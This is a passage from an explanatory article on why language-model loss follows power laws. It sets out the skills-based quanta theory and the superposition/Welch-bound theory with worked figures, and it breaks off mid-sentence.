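# Explaining neural scaling laws by discrete skills and by superposition

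## What scaling laws are and what needs explaining

A neural scaling law is a formula that relates a neural network's error to the number of its parameters, the amount of its training data, or the computation used to train it. In language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, error falls along very regular curves as these resources grow, and AI companies rely on the curves to plan training runs that are too expensive to repeat. Researchers first found the curves by measurement and later tried to explain them. In two families of explanation, the reasons lie inside the network, either in the skills it acquires or in the way it fits many concepts into a limited space.

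### Loss and power laws

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the tokens that actually come next get higher probabilities. The penalty on each of these tokens is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it. The penalty is 1 bit (0.69 nats, with the natural logarithm) for a token given a probability of one half, and about 10 bits for a token given a probability of one in a thousand. The average penalty over a large body of text is called the cross-entropy loss, or just the loss, and lower is better.

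No model can bring the loss to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. After "her favourite colour is", several words are reasonable, and even a perfect predictor has to spread its probability over them. The loss that a perfect predictor would still have is the irreducible loss, and the rest of a model's loss is the reducible loss.

In a power law, the reducible loss depends on some resource x as

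reducible loss = c / x^b

where x may be the number of parameters N, training tokens D, training steps S or the total compute. The exponent b sets how fast the loss falls as x grows, and the coefficient c sets how high the curve lies. Doubling x always multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor, 2^(-b), whether the model grows from one million parameters to two million or from one billion to two billion. Taking logarithms of both sides gives

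log(reducible loss) = log c − b · log x

which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. On log-log axes, where each equal step along an axis is a multiplication by ten, a power law is therefore a straight line. An exponential decline would plunge ever more steeply on the same axes. The total loss, floor included, starts out nearly straight and flattens as the floor comes closer.

### The Kaplan and Chinchilla formulas

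In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues published the measurements that made scaling laws famous. They trained transformers, the type of network behind almost all current language models, with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. When only model size limited performance, the loss fell with an exponent of 0.076. The exponent was 0.095 when data was the limit, and 0.050 for compute, provided that each compute budget was used to train a model of the best size.

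These exponents are small. At an exponent of 0.076, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95. Halving the reducible loss requires multiplying the parameter count by 2^(1/0.076), or about 9,000, so a model with one billion parameters would need nine trillion. Kaplan and colleagues fitted no floor, so in their formula the reducible loss is the whole loss. They pointed out that the trend must eventually level off, since natural language has an entropy above zero.

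Two years later a group at DeepMind put the floor in. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted

L = E + A/N^x + B/D^y

Here E is the irreducible loss, A/N^x is the loss from having only N parameters, and B/D^y is the loss from training on only D tokens. Their fit gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4 and B = 410.7, with exponents of 0.34 for parameters and 0.28 for data. The formula takes its usual name from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters that the group trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the formula gives a parameter term of 0.083 nats and a data term of 0.163, for a total loss of about 1.94. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues refitted the formula to a partial reconstruction of the data.

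| What shrinks | Exponent | Factor per doubling | Growth needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole loss, with parameters (2020 fit) | 0.076 | 0.95 | about 9,000 times |
| Whole loss, with data (2020 fit) | 0.095 | 0.94 | about 1,500 times |
| Whole loss, with compute (2020 fit) | 0.050 | 0.97 | about 1,000,000 times |
| Parameter term A/N^x (Chinchilla fit) | 0.34 | 0.79 | about 7.7 times |
| Data term B/D^y (Chinchilla fit) | 0.28 | 0.82 | about 12 times |

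The figures 9,000 and 7.7 differ because the first refers to the total loss and the second to the part above the floor. Most of Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 nats is floor. A formula without a floor fits the slow decline of the total with a small exponent, while a formula with a floor describes the faster decline of the small part above it. In *Neural Scaling Laws Trilogy* (2026), Yizhou Liu of MIT therefore treats the early exponents as biased and takes the Chinchilla values as the ones to explain. Comparing a theory with a measured exponent requires knowing whether the fitted formula included a floor.

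The formulas also implied different ways to use extra compute. For ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and the training data only 1.8 times larger. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should grow in equal proportion, and traced part of the disagreement to the earlier study's use of one learning-rate schedule for runs of every length. They tested their recommendation by training Chinchilla with the same compute as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with four times as many parameters. Chinchilla did better on a large range of tasks, which suggests that even a purely empirical curve can be worth a lot of money.

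### Smooth averages and abrupt abilities

These loss curves are smooth, but some abilities seem to appear suddenly as a model trains or as models get larger. Researchers dispute how many of the reported jumps are real. Kaplan and colleagues anticipated that a smooth loss curve might hide qualitative changes, just as the steady growth of an economy doesn't show which technologies drive it.

One well-documented case of abrupt learning is a copying circuit. Transformers contain attention heads, components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studies pairs of heads that work together to continue a repeated pattern. If the text contains A followed by B, and A appears again, the pair raises the probability of B. The first head records, at each token, which token came before it. The second, the induction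 head, uses those records to find the previous A, attends to the token that followed it, and copies that token. The rule works for any A and B, so it doesn't depend on memorising particular phrases.

In every model with more than one layer, induction heads formed in a narrow window, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. Olsson and colleagues also measured how much a model gains from earlier text by comparing how well it predicted the 500th token of a passage and the 50th. The gain was below 0.15 nats before the window and about 0.4 nats after it. On the opening of the first Harry Potter book, models became better at completing "The Dursleys", a name that recurs, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed every earlier "Mrs". One-layer models cannot form induction heads, which require chaining two heads across layers, and they showed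 no sudden increase in the gain.

The evidence that induction heads cause most of this gain is strong for small models, where removing the heads removes the gain, but only correlational for large ones. There is less doubt that the heads form suddenly. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) traces the abrupt change to the interaction of three smaller circuits. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports induction heads in all eight of the small open models it covers.

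So many tokens benefit from copying that the formation of induction heads leaves a visible bump in the loss curve, the only one that Olsson and colleagues found. Most abilities would leave no visible trace. Suppose that a skill matters for one token in ten thousand and cuts the loss on those tokens by 2 nats. The average loss then falls by 0.0002 nats, a hundredth of the variation that Kaplan and colleagues estimate between training runs with different random seeds. Many sudden gains of that size, at different moments, could add up to a curve that looks smooth. That possibility removes the apparent conflict between a smooth average loss and sudden abilities, but it does not explain why the sum should follow a power law or why the exponent has the value it has.

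### Width, depth and overlapping features

A transformer turns each token into a vector of m numbers and passes it through l layers, each of which adds an update; m is the model's width and l is its depth. Excluding the tables that turn tokens into vectors, a standard transformer has about N = 12 · l · m² parameters, so doubling the depth doubles the parameter count and doubling the width quadruples it. Kaplan and colleagues found that the split between depth and width hardly mattered over a wide range: a model with 6 layers and a width of 4,288 came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 layers and a width of 1,600. Most scaling laws therefore measure model size by N alone. Any account that ties part of the loss to width must also explain why the split matters so little.

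A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as whether the text is in French or whether a noun is plural. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider several definitions of the term without committing to any. They tentatively assume that each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of hidden vectors, and they consider the evidence for this good but incomplete. The network represents several features at once by adding their directions, each scaled in proportion to how strongly the feature is present.

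A language model has far more things to represent than it has dimensions. The 1,600-wide model above had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, more than thirty for each dimension, and it also had to represent more abstract concepts. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, illustrate the problem with six features and three dimensions. If three of the features have directions at right angles, like the edges that meet in the corner of a room, the network can read each of them without interference from the other two, but the remaining three features get no representation.

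Alternatively, all six can have a direction if the directions are not all at right angles. The most even arrangement places them along the six lines joining opposite corners of an icosahedron, the regular solid with twenty faces. The overlap between any two directions, which is the inner product of their unit vectors, is then about 0.45 in size, compared with 0 for a right angle. When one feature is fully active, a simple readout of any other picks up a false signal of that size. The square of the overlap, here 0.2, measures how much one feature disturbs another.

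Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions. It is useful when features are sparse, meaning rarely active, because sparse features seldom interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues trained a tiny network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. Liu and colleagues distinguish weak superposition, in which the network represents only the most frequent features and with little overlap, from strong superposition, in which it represents all of them, so they overlap.

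Much of what follows depends on how much more often some features occur than others. In word frequencies, this pattern is described by Zipf's law, by which the k-th most common word in a language has a frequency roughly proportional to 1/k. The second most common word therefore appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. This is also a power law, p(k) ∝ k^(-a), with a frequency exponent a close to 1. The fit is only approximate, and Piantadosi (2014), in *Zipf's word frequency law in natural language*, shows that real word counts have a reliable structure beyond it. Skills and concepts may follow a similar pattern, with a few needed constantly and many needed rarely, but this remains a hypothesis for skills because they are harder to count than words.

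### Two families of explanation

The first family of explanations treats the loss as a sum over discrete skills. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) suppose that a network either has a skill or lacks it, and that it learns the skills most often needed for prediction first. If the frequencies with which skills are needed follow a power law, the total loss from the missing skills also follows a power law, and averaging over many skills smooths out the sudden drop in loss from learning each one.

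The second family of explanations traces the loss to overlap between features. Liu and colleagues argue that language models are in strong superposition, meaning they represent nearly all features, but somewhat imprecisely. A wider network can place feature directions further apart, and the error from overlap shrinks in inverse proportion to width for a broad range of feature frequency distributions, including some that don't follow a power law.

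Researchers want to know which account is right, if either is, partly out of curiosity and partly to learn when scaling laws can be trusted. Kaplan and colleagues conceded that without a theory it was hard to tell when their laws would hold. That is still a concern. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula describes its own data well but predicts larger runs less accurately as the gap in compute widens.

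The larger benefit of explaining scaling laws would be efficiency. A fitted curve lets a company calculate how far the loss will fall with more compute, while a mechanism might show how to get the same reduction with less compute, by identifying what keeps the exponent so low. Yizhou Liu puts the current exponent for compute at about 1/6, after subtracting the irreducible loss, and speculates that new architectures could raise it to 1/2 at most. Halving the reducible loss would then take 4 times the compute, instead of the 64 times it takes today.

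## Theory: loss as a sum of skills learned in order of frequency

Michaud and colleagues derive the power law in the loss by assuming that a network learns skills in order, from the most common to the rarest. The algebra takes only a few lines, and most of the doubt about the theory concerns its assumptions.

### The three hypotheses

Michaud and colleagues call the items on the list quanta, after Max Planck's assumption in 1900 that energy comes in discrete packets. ("Quantization" in the sense of low-precision arithmetic is unrelated.) A quantum may be a fact, an algorithm or some other basic skill. To continue the text "2534 + 7261 =", a model could in principle memorise the answer, but for large enough numbers it needs a procedure for addition.

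Under the discreteness hypothesis, a prediction problem such as language modelling breaks down into a countable set of quanta, and a network either has a given quantum or lacks it. The network's loss then depends only on which quanta it has.

The hypothesis of a common order is that some quanta reduce the loss more than others, and that well-trained networks learn the most useful ones first. A large network therefore has all the quanta of a small one and more, and the loss depends only on n, the number of quanta learned.

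The last hypothesis is that the frequencies follow a power law. The k-th quantum helps predict a fraction p(k) of all tokens, with p(k) ∝ k^(-a).

Michaud and colleagues consider discreteness their riskiest assumption. Most abilities of language models seem to improve gradually, and it might be simpler to treat learning as smooth from the start. The common order is also an idealisation, since it ignores that some skills build on others. A model presumably can't learn long division before subtraction, however often long division is needed to predict text. The theory assumes a power law in the frequencies and explains how this leads to a power law in the loss, with a different exponent.

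### Adding up the missing skills

Two further assumptions simplify the sum: each token depends on at most one quantum, and learning any quantum lowers the loss by the same amount g on the tokens that depend on it. Michaud and colleagues call these single-skill tokens "monogenic", by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. They suspect that most tokens in real text depend on several quanta.

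A network with the first n quanta pays the extra cost g on every token that depends on a later one, so

reducible loss = g · [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + p(n+3) + …]

Write p(k) = k^(-a) / Z, where Z is the constant that makes the frequencies add up to 1. Replacing the sum by the area under the curve gives

reducible loss ≈ g / (Z · (a − 1)) · n^(-(a−1))

This is a power law in n with exponent a − 1. The exponent is one less than the frequency exponent a because many quanta are missing, though each one is rare. The n quanta between rank n and rank 2n each have a frequency of roughly n^(-a), so together they account for about n · n^(-a) = n^(-(a−1)) of all tokens.

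The frequencies have a finite sum only if a is greater than 1, so the classic form of Zipf's law, with a equal to 1, cannot hold for an infinite list.

Michaud and colleagues measured a parameter exponent of 0.083 on Pythia, a family of open language models, which corresponds to a = 1.083. With this value, the most common quantum applies to about 8% of tokens. A network that has learned the thousand most common quanta still lacks the quanta needed for 54% of tokens. Because rare quanta together account for so many tokens, this share falls slowly, to 30% after a million quanta and 17% after a billion.

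### From skills to parameters, data and steps

Engineers cannot directly choose n, the number of quanta a network learns. Deriving a scaling law for each resource they control therefore takes a separate assumption about how n grows with that resource.

For parameter scaling, Michaud and colleagues assume that every quantum needs the same number of parameters, r. A network with N parameters then has room for about N/r quanta, so n is proportional to N and the reducible loss falls as N^(-(a−1)). *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a language model that combines attention with recurrent layers, shows that the exponent stays the same if the number of parameters per quantum varies at random around a fixed average, because the differences balance out over many quanta. But if rarer skills tended to need more parameters, n would grow more slowly than N.

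The scaling law for data follows from assuming that a network learns a quantum only if the training set contains at least t examples that use it. A set of D tokens contains about D · p(k) examples of the k-th quantum, so the last quantum learned, the n-th, satisfies D · p(n) = t. Solving for n gives n ∝ (D/t)^(1/a), so the reducible loss falls as D^(-(a−1)/a). This derivation applies when the network can train on the data as many times as needed, so that only the content of the training set limits what it learns.

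The data exponent is smaller than the parameter exponent because new text mostly repeats common skills. Suppose the threshold is 100 examples and a is 1.083. A billion tokens then contain enough examples to learn about 280,000 quanta. Ten billion tokens are enough for 8.4 times as many, whereas a network with ten times the parameters can hold ten times as many.

When training steps are the limit, the number of quanta learned depends on how fast the model learns each one. Michaud and colleagues assume that learning a quantum takes a number of steps proportional to 1/p(k), because a skill that comes up half as often gets half as much training signal. The model learns all quanta in parallel, at different speeds. If the most common one takes T steps, the n-th takes T · n^a, so S steps are enough for n = (S/T)^(1/a) quanta. The exponent is again (a − 1)/a. When a model sees each token only once,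 as has been usual for large language models, the number of steps and the amount of data grow together, and the derivations for steps and data agree.

| Frequency exponent a | Parameter exponent a − 1 | Data and step exponent (a − 1)/a | Growth in parameters to halve reducible loss | Growth in data or steps to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.048 | about 1,000,000 times | about 2,100,000 times |
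| 1.083 | 0.083 | 0.077 | about 4,200 times | about 8,500 times |
| 1.34 | 0.34 | 0.25 | about 7.7 times | about 15 times |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 4 times |

Small differences in a have very large effects when a is close to 1, so predicting the scaling exponent from the frequencies of skills would require measuring those frequencies very precisely.

The choice of a also depends on whether the loss floor is subtracted. The measured exponent of 0.083 describes the decline of the whole loss, but the theory covers only the reducible part. The Chinchilla parameter exponent would imply a = 1.34, so the value 1.083 is best read as an illustration.

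One prediction can be tested without knowing what the skills are. If the parameter exponent is b, the data exponent should be b/(b + 1), which is always smaller. Michaud and colleagues compared this with published pairs of exponents and found the published values too messy to support or contradict it.

### Unequal gains and permanent gaps

The assumption that every quantum is worth the same amount g is convenient but not obviously true. A rare word, for example, is harder to guess without the relevant knowledge than a common one, so learning to predict it should save more. Michaud and colleagues work out a case in which a model without the k-th quantum does no better than guess from overall frequencies, at a cost of −log p(k), and a model with it predicts perfectly. The reducible loss becomes

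n^(-(a−1)) · (A + B · log n)

where A and B are constants that depend on a. For very large n the logarithm changes so slowly that the curve approaches the original power law, and Michaud and colleagues describe the correction as small.

At a = 1.083, however, the correction isn't small. After a million quanta, the curve's slope on log-log axes would be about 0.048 instead of 0.083, and after a billion it would still be only 0.055. Over the range that an experiment could cover, the curve would look like a power law with the wrong exponent. The correction disappears in another of their cases, where learning a quantum multiplies the probability of the right token by a fixed factor. Each quantum, common or rare, then lowers the loss on the tokens that depend on it by the logarithm of that factor, and the loss follows a pure power law again.

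So the exponent depends on frequency multiplied by gain. If the gain rose or fell as a power of the rank, the loss would still follow a power law, but with an exponent other than a − 1.

Michaud returned to the theory in a January 2026 essay, *On neural scaling and the quanta hypothesis*, and considered a model that can never learn some of the quanta. If it misses every M-th one, perhaps because its architecture can't carry out the computation, its loss still falls with the same exponent but levels off at a higher value.

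This is because a power law has the same shape at every scale. Removing every tenth quantum takes away about a tenth of the tail wherever the tail begins, so the part of the loss that the model can still eliminate shrinks by a constant factor and keeps its shape. The missing quanta add a fixed g · M^(-a) to the loss. For M = 10 and a = 1.083, that is about 8% of the total loss reduction from learning all the quanta.

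This makes the hypothesis of a common order less fragile than it looks, since a network can skip many skills on the list without changing the exponent. It also complicates the idea of irreducible loss, because the floor that researchers fit to a family of models may include loss from skills those models could never learn, as well as from the unpredictability of text. Two architectures with the same exponent could differ in which skills they can learn, and the difference would appear only in the fitted floor and the coefficient. But if skipped skills became more common further down the list, the exponent would change too.

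### A learner that only memorises

The link between Zipf's law and the data exponent predates the quanta model. In *Learning Curve Theory*, Hutter (2021) looked for the simplest learner that could produce a power law with a small exponent. Standard statistical models with a fixed number of parameters usually have exponents of 1/2 or 1, far above those of language models. Hutter conjectured that smaller exponents require data of unbounded complexity, so that there is always more to learn.

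His learner is a lookup table. It sees a series of items, each with a label, and stores them all. When an item comes up again, it recalls the label, and when an item is new, it makes an error. One example is therefore enough to learn an item, and no amount of experience with other items helps. The chance of an error after D examples is the chance that the next item is one the learner has never seen:

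expected error = sum over k of p(k) · (1 − p(k))^D

Here (1 − p(k))^D is the probability that item k has not appeared in D draws, and p(k) is the probability that it appears now. Common items contribute almost nothing because the learner has already seen them, and each very rare item contributes little because it hardly ever comes up. Most of the error comes from items with a frequency of around 1/D. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent a, the error falls as D^(-(a−1)/a), the same data exponent as in the quanta model. Requiring 1,000 examples to learn an item instead of 1 changes only the coefficient, not the exponent.

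Hutter also considered other distributions. With a finite number of equally common items, the error falls exponentially. If the frequencies fall exponentially with rank, the error falls as 1/D, a much steeper power law than in language models. Distributions more lopsided than that also give something close to 1/D. A power law in the error is therefore weak evidence of a power law in the frequencies. In this model, the small exponent is better evidence of a Zipf-like distribution.

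Hutter ran a test on real text, the first 20,469 words of a book. The word frequencies were close to Zipf's law, with the value of a near 1, and the learning curve for memorising the words was close to a power law. Any book has a finite vocabulary, so the curve eventually falls faster than the fitted power law. The quanta model's curve would do the same if its list of skills were finite.

The lookup table has a noisy learning curve. At a = 2, the expected error after 100 examples is about 9%, but the learner is either right or wrong on a single trial, so the standard deviation is about 28 percentage points. Averaging the errors over the whole run removes most of the noise and leaves the exponent unchanged. Language-model losses are already averages over many tokens, so this noise hardly affects them. Chance also determines which rare items end up in the training set, but Michaud and colleagues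 point out that this matters less when the threshold is well above one example.

Hutter called the lookup table totally unrealistic as a model of deep learning, but suggested that it captures a true reason for scaling with data. The table doesn't generalise. It also has no size limit, so it has no scaling law for parameters. The quanta model adds a scaling law for parameters and replaces memorised items with skills that apply to text the network has never seen. This is a far more plausible account of a language model, but it leaves open what the skills are.

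### Learning as a moving frontier

Zou, Gong and colleagues (2026) generalize the argument in *Effective Frontiers*. They let a network learn a pattern partly, with a remaining error between 0 and 1, and assume only that it never learns a rarer pattern better than a more common one. When patterns are ranked by frequency, a frontier then separates the mostly learned ones from the mostly unlearned ones. If the frontier lies at rank n, the reducible loss is proportional to n^(-(a−1)), whatever resource determines the frontier's position. The scaling law for a resource therefore follows from how fast n grows with that resource.

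Their theorem requires the blurred zone around the frontier to become negligible compared with n. The lookup table doesn't satisfy this, since its blurred zone grows in proportion to n, but a direct calculation gives the same exponent. Zou and colleagues prove a similar result for training time. If the learning curves of all patterns have the same shape once time is rescaled according to each pattern's frequency, that shape affects only the coefficient. The power law therefore doesn't require sudden learning, so the explanation depends less on the hypothesis of discreteness, but one also can't infer sudden learning from a power law in the loss.

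The general version adds two constants, γ and β. The frontier advances with parameters as N^γ, where γ is at most 1 and represents how efficiently the architecture uses its capacity, so the parameter exponent becomes γ(a − 1). The time to learn a pattern is proportional to p(k)^(-β), so the exponent for training steps becomes (a − 1)/(aβ). Michaud and colleagues assumed that γ and β are both 1. Zou and colleagues argue from the mathematics of deep linear networks, which are simplified networks without nonlinear steps, that β should be at least 2, because common patterns get a head start that compounds. Their own small network had β near 2 and γ near 0.5.

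With a = 1.083, those values would lower the step exponent from 0.077 to 0.038 and the parameter exponent from 0.083 to about 0.04. This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test, because a measured parameter exponent of 0.083 could come from a = 1.083 and γ = 1 or from a = 1.166 and γ = 0.5. Only the data exponent still depends on the frequencies alone.

### Parameters and data together

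The formulas so far assume that only one resource is scarce. In practice, a company chooses model size and the amount of data together, so it needs a formula that includes both.

The most direct way to combine them is to say that a network learns as many quanta as the tighter limit allows. If its capacity allows a million quanta and its data only half a million, it learns half a million. The reducible loss is then the larger of two terms:

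reducible loss = max( A / N^(a−1), B / D^((a−1)/a) )

Zou and colleagues adopt a rule of this kind, with a third term for training steps, and use it to derive how best to allocate compute. The limits should be equal, because capacity beyond what the data can fill is wasted, and so is data beyond what the network can store. With γ equal to 1, the amount of data should grow as N^a. Compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so the best model size grows as compute to the power 1/(1 + a). At a = 1.083, the best way to use ten times the compute is to train a model about 3.0 times larger on 3.3 times the data. This is very close to the equal growth that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended.

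Zou and colleagues also present Kaplan and colleagues' older advice as the solution for unlimited data, where the trade-off is between parameters and training steps. Their constants don't support this. With β near 2, model size should grow by a factor of only two to three for ten times the compute, depending on γ, while Kaplan and colleagues recommended a factor of about 5.5.

The maximum rule has a more basic fault, which Michaud discusses in the essay. Once data is the tighter limit, making the network larger has no effect at all. Real networks behave differently: larger ones learn more from the same data and reach a given loss with fewer examples. Michaud therefore proposed a smoother formula, in which both limits always matter to some degree:

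L = E + ( A/N + B/D^(1/a) )^(a−1)

The bracketed expression is proportional to 1/n. The second term vanishes when data is unlimited, which gives the parameter exponent a − 1 again, and the first term vanishes when network size is unlimited, which gives the data exponent (a − 1)/a again.

Suppose the parameters alone would allow a million quanta, and so would the data alone. The network learns a million quanta under the maximum rule and 500,000 under the smoother formula. Doubling the parameters changes nothing under the maximum rule, but under the smoother formula it raises the count to about 667,000 and cuts the reducible loss by about 2% at a = 1.083. The larger network could also reach the same loss as the smaller one with about 36% less data.

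The formula also differs from Chinchilla's, which adds separate terms for parameters and data, so that a given increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model size. In Michaud's formula, more data helps a small network less, because the network has no room for the extra skills. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that this interaction matters when models train repeatedly on limited data.

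The hypotheses don't lead to this particular formula, however. As Xu and colleagues note, they determine what happens when one resource is unlimited, and many smooth curves connect the two extremes. Xu and colleagues add a constant ρ that controls how sharply one limit gives way to the other:

L = E + ( A/N^ρ + B/D^(ρ/a) )^((a−1)/ρ)

Setting ρ to 1 gives Michaud's formula, and a very large ρ gives the maximum rule. The theory doesn't determine ρ, so researchers have to fit it to training runs.

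## Theory: loss from features that share too few dimensions

The skills theory assumes that a network has capacity for a limited number of quanta, but does not specify what that capacity consists of. The second family of explanations starts from a concrete limit, the m dimensions of a hidden vector, and derives the error from storing many more than m features in that vector.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues observed superposition in a small network whose only task is to compress a list of numbers and then restore it. Liu and colleagues adapted this network to study scaling. The input has n numbers, one for each feature. (In the skills theory, n was instead the number of quanta learned.) Feature k is active with probability p(k), independently of the others. An active feature has a random strength between 0 and 2, and an inactive one has the value 0. On average E features are active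 at once, where E is the sum of all the p(k). (This E is unrelated to the loss floor E in the Chinchilla formula.)

The hidden vector h is again the sum of the active features' directions w(k), each multiplied by the feature's strength. To read feature k back, the network takes the inner product of h with w(k), adds a bias b(k), and replaces a negative result with zero, an operation known as a ReLU:

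output(k) = max(0, w(k) · h + b(k))

The loss is the squared difference between output and input, summed over all features and averaged over many inputs. Training adjusts the directions and the biases.

In the original version, all features were usually equally frequent, but errors on some features counted more than errors on others. Liu and colleagues weighted all errors equally and varied the frequencies instead, so a feature matters more only if it is active more often. Frequency then plays the same role as it does for quanta.

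The ReLU makes superposition worthwhile. Elhage and colleagues describe the loss of a linear network, which has no ReLU, as two competing terms. The first falls as more features get a direction of full length, and the second is the sum of the squared overlaps between directions. In this network, the second term always outweighs the gain from storing more than m features.

A ReLU removes part of the interference. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of three features in a plane, with directions 120 degrees apart and overlaps of −1/2. If one feature is active with strength 1, the inner products are 1, −1/2 and −1/2, and the ReLU turns the two false signals into zeros, so the network restores the input perfectly. But if all three features are equally active, their directions cancel out and the hidden vector is zero, so no readout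 could distinguish this input from an empty one. Sparsity makes such collisions rare. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive false signals by pushing them below zero, though it lowers the true signals a little.

The toy model has no transformer layers and does not predict the next token. At best, it describes the part of a language model's loss that comes from imprecise representation.

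### Weak superposition gives the skills sum again

Suppose the network gives the m most frequent features directions at right angles and drops the rest. It restores the first m features exactly. For a dropped feature it outputs zero, so the error is the square of the feature's strength, which averages 4/3 when the feature is active. Therefore

loss = (4/3) · [p(m+1) + p(m+2) + … + p(n)]

This is the sum over missing skills from the previous section, with the width m in place of the number of quanta learned and 4/3 in place of the gain g. If the frequencies follow a power law with exponent a above 1 and n is much larger than m, the loss falls as m^(-(a−1)). Liu and colleagues point out that models of discrete skills give the same results as their weak case.

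However, the two theories have different measures of capacity. The number of quanta grows in proportion to N, but the width of a transformer of fixed depth grows only as the square root of N, so one feature per dimension would give a parameter exponent of (a−1)/2. Zou and colleagues obtain this exponent for an architecture with γ = 1/2. Weak superposition is one possible reason a network might use its parameters so inefficiently.

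In weak superposition, the loss follows a power law only if the feature frequencies do. If they fall exponentially with rank k, for example in proportion to e^(-k/400), the loss shrinks by a factor of e for every 400 dimensions added. If they decline linearly to zero at rank n, the loss is roughly proportional to (n − m)² and barely changes until the width m approaches the number of features.

In the borderline case of Zipf's law with a equal to 1, the frequencies have a finite sum only because the list of features is finite. With 50,000 features and 4,096 dimensions, the dropped features would account for 22% of all activations. With 8,192 dimensions, they would still account for 16%.

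### The Welch bound

In strong superposition, every feature has a vector of length close to 1, and the error comes from overlaps between these vectors. The minimum error therefore depends on how small the overlaps can be.

Write the inner products of all n directions in an n-by-n table. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal adds up to n. Because the directions lie in m dimensions, the table, viewed as a matrix, has at most m eigenvalues that aren't zero, and these also add up to n. The squares of all the entries in the table add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues. That total is smallest when the m eigenvalues are equal, at n/m each, which makes it m · (n/m)² = n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal and dividing by the n(n−1) other entries gives

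mean squared overlap ≥ (n − m) / (m(n − 1))

This is a form of the Welch bound, which L. Welch published in 1974 as a lower bound on the overlap between signals. For six features in three dimensions it gives 0.2, exactly the value for the icosahedron. Shi and colleagues explain that the mean square overlap reaches the minimum whenever the directions cover the space evenly, even if the individual overlaps differ. For example, five features arranged as a pentagon have overlaps of about 0.31 and −0.81, and their mean square of 0.375 is the lowest possible in two dimensions.

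When n is much larger than m, the bound is close to 1/m. Doubling the width of a network with 50,000 features has these effects:

| | 4,096 dimensions | 8,192 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum mean squared overlap | 2.2 × 10^(-4) | 1.0 × 10^(-4) |
| 1/m, for comparison | 2.4 × 10^(-4) | 1.2 × 10^(-4) |
| Typical size of an overlap | 0.015 | 0.010 |
| Share of activations lost if the network dropped features instead (a = 1) | 22% | 16% |

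Directions chosen at random have a mean squared overlap of 1/m, only 9% above the lower bound at a width of 4,096. Overlaps can therefore shrink in inverse proportion to width even if training doesn't find a special arrangement of directions. The lower bound alone wouldn't show this, because the overlaps in real networks could be much larger.

### From overlap to loss

Without the ReLU, these tiny overlaps would cause more error than dropping a feature. At a width of 4,096, one feature active with strength 1 produces false signals in 49,999 others, and the squares of those signals add up to about 11, whereas dropping the feature would add a squared error of only 1.

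If the overlaps are spread out like those of random directions, setting every bias to −0.06, four times the typical size of an overlap, pushes almost all the false signals below zero. The active feature then comes back as 0.94 instead of 1, a squared error of 0.0036. At a width of 8,192 the overlaps are smaller, so a bias of −0.04 is enough and the error is 0.0016. False signals and biases shrink by the same factor, and the loss shrinks by the square of that factor. The ReLU therefore makes the loss far lower, but the loss still falls with width as about 1/m.

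Each feature's frequency determines how much its error counts in the average. If all the errors shrink as 1/m, their weighted average does too, whether or not the frequencies follow a power law. In a transformer of fixed depth, a loss proportional to 1/m would fall as N^(-1/2). If depth grew in proportion to width, N would be proportional to m³ and the loss would fall as N^(-1/3), close to the Chinchilla exponent of 0.34. However, depth would then contribute its own error, which the toy model doesn't include.

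Only the Welch bound is a theorem here. Liu and colleagues considered inputs with a single active feature and argued that each term in the loss should scale as 1/m, but they did not solve for the directions and biases that minimise the loss. Shi and colleagues caution that the error bound derived from squared overlaps applies to linear readouts of features with equal variance and does not directly limit the error of a readout with a ReLU.

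The step from squared error to the cross-entropy loss of language models is also an approximation. Liu and colleagues take a hidden vector that points exactly in the direction of the correct next token and expand the cross-entropy in powers of its overlaps with other tokens. They assume that the first-order terms reflect correlations in the text and don't depend on width, so the squared overlaps are the leading terms that depend on width. The argument also requires that the lengths of the token vectors change little as models get wider.

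### Very skewed frequencies

The best arrangement for equally important features gives every pair an overlap of the same size, equal to the square root of the Welch bound. In m dimensions, such an arrangement can contain at most m(m+1)/2 directions, or about m²/2. The limit is 6 for three dimensions, which the icosahedron reaches, and about 8.4 million for 4,096 dimensions. This limit applies only when all overlaps are the same size. Elhage and colleagues note that the number of nearly perpendicular directions can grow exponentially with m if overlaps up to a small fixed size are allowed.

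Liu and colleagues nevertheless use m²/2 as an estimate of how many features a network can represent well. They picture the most frequent m²/2 features as well separated, with squared overlaps around 1/m, and the rest as squeezed together, with overlaps that may not shrink at all as the network gets wider. In the worst case the squeezed features contribute an error proportional to their total frequency. If the frequencies follow a power law with a above 1, that total is

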